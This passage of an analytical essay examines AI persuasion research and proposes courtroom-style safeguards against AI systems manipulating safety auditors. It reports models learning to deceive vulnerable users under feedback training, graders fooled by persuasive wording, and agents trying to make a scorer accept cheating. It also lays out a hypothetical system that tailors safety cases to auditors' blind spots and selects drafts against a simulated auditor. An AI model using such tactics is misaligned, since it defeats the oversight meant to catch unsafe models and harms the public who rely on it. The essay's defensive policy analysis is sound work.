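None of the personalization methods the researchers used added more than one point. Personalization can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and the participants apparently responded in much the same way. Research on juries similarly finds that demographic traits are poor predictors of verdicts.

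Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive but less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. A model may get more claims wrong simply because it makes more of them.

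The large number of claims AI systems make also seems to explain why they can now out-persuade skilled humans in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers later coached the debaters and restricted the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead disappeared.

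A lawyer delivering an AI-written closing argument would speak at human speed and probably lose much of this advantage. An auditor or regulator reading an AI system's long written answers would have less protection.

Listeners were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. When people answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is less reassuring for litigants than for voters, because a jury usually begins deliberating soon after closing arguments.

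Targeted persuasion can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of charity appeals. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A lawyer who relied on software that misread a juror's old posts could therefore be worse off than one with no profile. If a well-fitted argument gained as much as a badly fitted one lost, the profile would have to be right more than half the time to be worth using.

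Most of these experiments measured opinions rather than decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures. A shift of several points on an opinion scale therefore does not show how much the chance of a guilty verdict would change.

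No published experiment seems to have measured how mock jurors or sitting judges decide after an AI system tailors arguments to each of them. Wu's JuryBench varied the fit between defendants and jurors, but its main experiment used simulated jurors. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes models that help lawyers rehearse by imitating the questions individual justices ask. It assesses whether those questions are realistic and useful for practice, but not whether lawyers who practice this way win more votes.

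### Training on approval

A developer can make a model more persuasive without giving it any information about the person it will try to persuade. People rate the model's answers, or choose the better of two, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to make chatbots helpful, but raters can reward an answer that only looks right.

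*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model with human feedback could make its errors harder to catch. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether the model's answers were correct. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for reading questions and 18.3 percent for programming problems.

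Those findings are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, so the claims are unproven rather than refuted.

Micah Carroll, one of these critics, had earlier co-written *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which found evidence of a similar danger in models trained on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

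This behavior would be hard to catch with spot checks. If 2 percent of conversations involved vulnerable users, an auditor who read 50 at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of those conversations. However, the users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often training on real people's approval has this result.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training increased sales, votes and engagement, but it also produced misleading product descriptions, inflammatory political rhetoric and invented facts.

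Hackenburg and Tappin's team supplied better evidence from real people. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The training data recorded changes of opinion, which are closer than approval to what a litigant would want to optimize.

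Training on approval can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The exact cause of sycophancy is hard to establish because, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier evidence is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the training algorithm. An auditor who questions a sycophantic model may hear mainly what the auditor already believes.

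### How much feedback a model can use

Jury consultants work with very little data by comparison. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points for a panel of 36 mock jurors, but only about one point for 10,000 rated exchanges:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.0098

Getting that many responses would take 278 mock trials with 36 people each. At $60,000 per trial, a law firm partner's estimate in 2004, they would cost nearly $17 million.

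Comparing two versions of an argument doubles the margin of error if each version gets half the exchanges. The table includes the number of conversations used to train the reward model.

| Rated exchanges | Margin for one approval rate | Margin for the difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | ± 2.0 points |
| 56,283 | ± 0.4 points | ± 0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | ± 0.1 points | ± 0.2 points |

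Training makes many small adjustments to the model rather than testing each phrase separately in this way, and a slight preference that recurs across thousands of ratings can add up. The calculation shows how small a preference the data could reveal.

Suppose one way of presenting a weak point raises approval by three percentage points. An ordinary mock jury could not detect the difference, and it would rarely matter in a single trial. Over 10,000 decisions, it would add about 300 approvals. A model could learn to use it even if neither the developer nor the evaluators had noticed.

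More feedback does not correct every error. If a few people supply most of the ratings, 10,000 exchanges contain less information than the formula suggests. Ratings also measure approval, which may be a poor guide to how someone would vote on a jury. They mostly show what persuades people in general, not what persuades a particular juror, who gives only one verdict.

Other evaluators make thousands of decisions. An agency that reviews similar applications every week leaves a long record of what it accepts. An AI grader can provide even more feedback, because a developer with access to it can submit as many slightly different versions of the same work as the budget allows.

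### When the evaluator is an AI model

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work, and some researchers have proposed using them to assist judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI graders on mathematics problems, where persuasive wording should be irrelevant. All 14 were susceptible to it, and they frequently gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained it. Combining several kinds of persuasion made the bias worse.

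Filtering out obvious rhetoric might not keep evaluators from being misled. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on questions about images, using 41 techniques for writing a misleading explanation. Three AI models, including one of the judges and the model that wrote the explanations, rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained. They agreed closely on which techniques used the most. But their ratings had almost no correlation with how much the explanations harmed the judges' performance, so a calm, plausible explanation could do as much damage as a pushy one.

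The speaker's supposed identity also matters. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) kept a patient's case the same and varied who was trying to persuade the AI system. The systems tended to resist junior clinicians but more often followed senior ones, even when the senior clinician was wrong. Nationality, institution and repeated pressure also had an effect. Such deference could lead a system to abandon a correct decision, although deferring to an experienced doctor is often sensible.

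*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to lawyers. It used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments, some for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model on different settings, then received the facts and one argument from each side, about 24,000 times in all.

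Each advocate appeared at random on either side of a case. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that result as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate won 75 of 100 contests, the score would be 0.25, the distance between 75 percent and 50 percent.

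Every AI judge favored some advocates over others. The stronger advocate won an average of 58 to 71 percent of contests, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 percent and just over 90 percent. Advocate strength mattered less with the large commercial models, where the stronger advocate won an average of about 60 to 63 percent of contests, than with the large open models, where it won 64 to 70 percent.

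A low score does not necessarily mean good judgment, because an AI judge could also seem hard to persuade if it can't tell a good argument from a bad one or decides partly by which argument comes first. Suttle and Lillis found signs that this was true of at least some models. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the narrowest gap between the strongest and weakest advocates when run with minimal reasoning.

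A high score isn't always a fault, either. A judge should change their mind when a lawyer raises a good point, and cases that divided human judges have no agreed right answer. But presentation may have mattered as well as content. The researchers also gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case, which should have helped the weaker advocates find the best points, and the win rates changed little. The contests among AI judges had no matching decisions by human judges, so they can't show whether AI judges are easier to sway than human judges.

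An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2025), compared AI with human judges on a different question. It gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already considered. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. A moving story might therefore work better on a human judge than on an AI system, while a claim of authority or a plausible but false explanation might work better on the AI system.

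AI agents may also try to influence their graders without being asked. In August 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face had tried to learn how their evaluation was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' efforts over several days to make the scorer accept cheating.

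### Auditors and officials

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the people who audit it. Nobody appears to have measured how well an AI system can influence trained auditors, regulators or other officials. Most participants in the persuasion experiments were online volunteers who had no duty to get the answer right. An auditor has training, records to check and a reputation to protect, but may also have a deadline and far more material to read.

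Knowing more about an issue seems to give people modest protection against AI persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, the models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But knowing about a political issue differs from being trained to examine evidence. The federal judges in *Judge AI* had plenty of training, yet a sympathetic portrait influenced them.

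Teaching people how AI works may help them resist being persuaded by it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Those who did it had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI system afterwards. However, they were also less persuaded by a charity appeal that the researchers considered ethical. An auditor with this training might resist an AI system's misleading explanations but also reject some accurate ones.

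Research on auditors has mostly examined how they respond to AI tools that advise them. According to a review in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), auditors who feel their digital skills are in question give less weight to specialists' advice that relies on AI. Other studies describe people trusting automated evidence too much or deferring to the tool. Auditors can evidently trust AI too little or too much, but a tool that gives advice differs from a system defending its own work.

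Researchers could test the more worrying case directly by planting errors in a set of files, randomly giving auditors either the plain files or the same files with an AI system's written defense, and counting the errors each group missed. If the defense raised the share of missed errors from 20 to 30 percent, a study would need about 290 independent judgments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. That is a small number by the standards of AI training, but professional auditors are much harder to recruit than online volunteers.

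## Which courtroom limits could govern AI persuasion of evaluators

Suppose an AI developer must convince three auditors that a new model is safe before releasing it. The developer has one of its own AI systems write the auditors a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The auditors' names and earlier reports are public. The system can learn from the reports what evidence each auditor trusts, what questions they usually ask and which topics they rarely comment on.

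Parts of this already happen. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a new model: training did not reward it for undermining its developers' control, strong tests found no tendency to do so, it never tried to do so while working inside the company, and any attempt would have been visible in its reasoning. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

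There are also few reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months.

Nobody appears to have reported a developer fitting a safety case to particular auditors, so that part of the example is hypothetical. But Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions during training. A system trained this way might adapt to the auditors without anyone asking it to.

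### Why the auditors have less protection than a jury

Most of the reasons for tolerating jury consulting are weak or absent here. In a trial, each side's lawyer can answer the other. In the example, nobody is assigned to argue that the model is unsafe, so the auditors must find the weak points themselves and decide how much they matter, as if jurors had to cross-examine the witnesses.

Evaluators also have far fewer people than the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile but specific critique, contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. An AI system may therefore read a safety case before any person does, and persuasive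 wording can mislead AI graders too.

The example has no judge either. Worse, the developer may choose its own auditors. A lawyer in an American trial can strike a handful of jurors, but a company that hires its reviewers can reject anyone it doesn't want. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a voluntary review when they expect a good result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that evaluators who hope for a job at the company, or for an invitation to the next review, have a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman argues that a published independence standard for evaluators doesn't cover pending job offers and can't address the incentive of future access.

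Weak prediction protects jurors partly because a lawyer can do so little with a slightly better guess. The lawyer has perhaps six strikes and gives one closing argument. An AI system can write 1,000 drafts and submit the one that a simulated auditor likes best. If the simulated auditor's ratings have a correlation of r with the real auditor's, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the winning draft should appeal to the real auditor more than an average draft by

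r × m

standard deviations. Here m is the highest value one would expect among that many random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.5 for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The table uses two figures from research on jurors, 2 percent of variance explained for demographics and 20 percent for detailed attitude questions. They describe differences between people rather than between drafts, so they are only a rough guide.

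| Drafts tried | Share of drafts the winner should beat, 2% of variance explained | The same, 20% explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 75% |
| 100 | 64% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 93% |

Even a poor simulation of an auditor is somewhat more useful when it can easily be rerun on new drafts. How much this matters depends on how far the wording of a safety case affects the decision, which nobody has measured. The winning draft may also have scored well because of a quirk of the simulation that the real auditor doesn't share.

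Courts draw jurors at random and dismiss them after the verdict, whereas AI auditors are a small group of specialists who do the job repeatedly. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the stronger schemes lawmakers have proposed, such as one in Massachusetts. Each report these auditors publish gives the next system more information about them. Auditors also benefit from experience, because they can look for tricks they discovered in earlier audits, which jurors rarely get the chance to do.

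Three auditors can discuss the case as a jury would, but how well this protects against persuasion depends heavily on their voting rule. Suppose a persuasive document raises each auditor's chance of missing a serious flaw from 20 to 30 percent, and they judge independently. Under majority rule, the chance that at least two miss it rises from 10 to 22 percent. If a single objection can stop the release, all three have to miss it, and the chance rises from 0.8 to 2.7 percent. Requiring unanimous approval is a simple safeguard, though one overcautious auditor could then block a safe model. The safeguard is also weaker than these figures suggest if the same technique tends to work on all three.

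The remaining courtroom limit is professional accountability. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. But a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose a license, while a manager who approves a misleading safety case has no license to lose, and the AI system that wrote it can't be disciplined in that way either. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a named senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. A developer could also make that person accountable for how it presents its evidence.

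### What existing rules cover

The closest thing to a general law on AI manipulation is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

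Parts of the provision fit the auditors' case well. It counts harm to other people, which matters because a wrongly approved model may do the auditors themselves no harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the provision targets influence that a person does not notice, and it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. If the developer's system had learned by itself to put bad results where a particular auditor seldom looks, the company could not avoid the provision simply by saying that it never asked for this.

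It is less clear whether the Act applies at all. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that, on the Commission's reading, the Act does not cover research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for real-world testing. A developer could argue that a safety case for an unreleased model is part of development. A regulator could reply that the system writing the document is already in use, even if the model it describes is not. No court appears to have decided the point.

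Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities only when they are due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it does not cover an auditor's habit of trusting tidy graphs.

Developers' own policies on manipulation are written mostly with ordinary users or the general public in mind. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. But it does not count persuasive writing as dishonest when a user has requested it, so it is less clear how its honesty rule would apply if a manager asked for a one-sided safety case.

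In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the problem through other policies. One of these, a 2025 version of its Model Spec, barred help with political manipulation of specific people or groups. That rule restricts targeted persuasion, but it doesn't cover safety audits because they aren't political. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Even if a model misled only three auditors, their mistake could affect a great many people.

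Other rules require outside scrutiny but don't limit how a company may try to influence the people doing it. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit.

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with continuing access much like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require this of every leading developer. Among other things, the proposal would also make testing by government agencies or licensed organizations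 mandatory and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

A government with that power would be the referee that the auditors' example lacks. It would partly answer one of Gyges's lesser objections to the September plan, that Anthropic could remove METR at will, whereas bank supervisors work for the government. It would do less about the objection Gyges considers most serious, METR's close ties to Anthropic. Embedding would also put a few known evaluators in daily contact with the company they are judging, and none of the five principles, as Stanton summarizes them, limits how the company or its AI systems may try to win them over. The proposal also comes from the head of a company it would regulate.

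Practice varies in the meantime. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, but Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Rules that could be borrowed

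Court practice suggests several rules for the auditors' example. No regulator seems to have adopted any of these rules in the form described here for AI persuasion, although some of the rules build on published proposals.

A lawyer may not talk privately with jurors. Applying that rule strictly to auditors would do more harm than good, because embedded evaluation depends on informal contact. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could hide an AI agent's activity from the monitoring system, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Auditors who saw only formal submissions could easily have missed it. Employees may also tell an auditor about worries they have never raised with a manager, and most would stop if someone recorded every conversation.

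A narrower rule would restrict only the developer's AI systems and leave its employees free to talk to the auditors. The systems could address the auditors only through a channel that an outside overseer can read, and perhaps only to answer their questions. This would slow down some useful exchanges, since asking an AI system may be the fastest way to understand a large codebase. It also wouldn't prevent employees from using charm to influence the auditors.

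The French approach would forbid the developer to model named auditors. A broad ban would be hard to defend, because reading an auditor's earlier reports is a sensible way to learn what evidence they will want, and outsiders should be able to study whether some auditors are more lenient than others. It makes more sense to forbid the developer to use predictions of a particular auditor's approval to train a system or choose drafts. Even that would be hard to enforce, because a general-purpose model's training data may already include the auditors' reports. Removing the auditors' names from the drafting system's instructions would help a little.

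Any such rule should also cover data that the developer collects for other reasons. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies protect trade secrets by logging evaluators' activity on company-managed devices. These logs could show which files each evaluator opened and how long they spent on each one, which would be more useful for profiling than any published report. The developer's security staff could withhold the logs from everyone who works on the safety case.

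Rotation addresses the same problem by making the auditors harder to predict. If an overseer drew three auditors at random from a pool of 12 after the developer submitted its document, there would be 220 possible panels, and a document aimed at one auditor would have a 25 percent chance of reaching that person. The developer could still write for the pool as a whole. Rotation also guards against auditors becoming too friendly with the developer, and Charnock and colleagues cite precedents in nuclear power, banking and financial auditing.

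One drawback is that new auditors have to learn how the developer's systems work. The field also has so few qualified people that it may be unable to fill a pool of 12. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less demanding substitute, in which the embedded evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

Concealing the auditors' identities would go further, but it could only work for people who review documents from outside, since embedded auditors work on site. It would also make conflicts of interest harder to expose. Gyges was able to argue that METR was too close to Anthropic because METR had disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies. An overseer could privately check anonymous auditors for such ties, but the public would then have to trust the overseer.

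American courts let lawyers keep their mock trials secret. The opposite rule could require the developer in the example to save every draft it tested, along with the scores and the reasons for choosing the final version, for an overseer to inspect. If the scores rose when a draft stopped mentioning a failed test, the overseer would know to examine that omission. Justice Jackson worried in *Hickman* about lawyers free-riding on their opponents' work, but that concern matters less here because the overseer is not a competitor.

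His colleagues' other worry, that people would stop writing things down, is more convincing. Employees might keep frank doubts out of a draft. But automated testing is harder to do without records, since a system that compares 1,000 drafts has to store and score them. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear the same for its discarded drafts. A law could limit the use of those drafts to oversight, though this would disadvantage people who later sue the company.

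The auditors need an opposing advocate more than any other part of a trial. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to this by proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies to host several evaluation organizations and encourage them to publish their disagreements. Neither proposes appointing someone to argue against release.

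In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems debate each other before a human judge, much as opposing lawyers do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60 percent without any help. However, the debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, and there may be no such text to settle a dispute over whether a new model is safe.

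The advocate would need equal means, including access to the same models, computing power and internal records. Otherwise, the auditors might only learn which side had the better AI system. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, so money may be available for this, but an advocate paid by the developer has an obvious reason to hold back. Anthropic says that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding.

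Finally, the American Bar Association expects lawyers to understand in general terms how jury selection software works before they rely on it. Developers could similarly be required to explain how their system wrote the safety case, what feedback had shaped the system, and what information it had about the auditors. The auditors would need to take the same care with any AI tools they use to read the document. These requirements would take little effort to meet, but developers can't disclose habits they don't know their system has learned, and a signed statement could make everyone less watchful.

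### Explanation or exploitation

All these restrictions face the objection that adapting to a listener is also how people explain things well. One auditor may want to see error rates first, while another wants to know how an attacker would get in. If a developer gave both the same dense 300-page document, it would avoid targeted persuasion but make a real danger easier to miss.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the technique would still work if the auditor knew about it. Putting the error rates first because the auditor is a statistician works just as well if the auditor is told why. But if a failed test is in an appendix because the auditor rarely comments on appendices, telling the auditor so would prompt them to check the appendix. Anthropic's warning sign for Claude is based on much the same idea, as was Victor Gold's objection to covert advocacy.

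The test is useful for managers deciding what to allow, but a technique could pass because the auditor wrongly feels immune to it. People can still be influenced by something after hearing about it, as when mock jurors kept distrusting hesitant speakers despite a warning.

An experiment could get around this by measuring what an adaptation does to the auditors' accuracy. The overseer would need a set of sound safety cases and a set with serious flaws planted in them. It would randomly give auditors either plain or adapted versions and count how many they approve. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

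| Version | Sound cases approved | Flawed cases approved | Approved cases that are sound, if half of all cases are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Adapted to explain | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| Adapted to exploit a weakness | 85% | 45% | 65% |

Both adaptations raise approval of sound cases by 15 points, so a developer that tested only sound cases would see no difference between them. Testing flawed cases too would reveal the difference, because a good explanation helps auditors tell sound cases from flawed ones, while an exploited weakness makes them approve more of both. Comparing approval rates for sound and flawed cases could also help define what Article 5 means by impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, although the Commission has not adopted such a measure.

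An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent, the usual standard, would require about 160 independent judgments of flawed cases in each group. There may not be enough auditors for that, and substitutes such as trainees or engineers from other fields might react differently. The experiment also can't clear an individual safety case, because nobody knows in advance whether the real model is safe. It would have to test the drafting system on practice cases, and the test would have to be repeated whenever the developer retrained that system.

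Many adaptations would probably have mixed results. Suppose one raises approval of sound cases by 20 percentage points and of flawed cases by 5, and half of all cases are sound. The adaptation does more good than harm only if approving a flawed model is less than four times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That may be true of a program that sorts email. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a wrong approval is likely to be far more than four times as bad, so the overseer should reject the adaptation even though it makes the auditors right more often.
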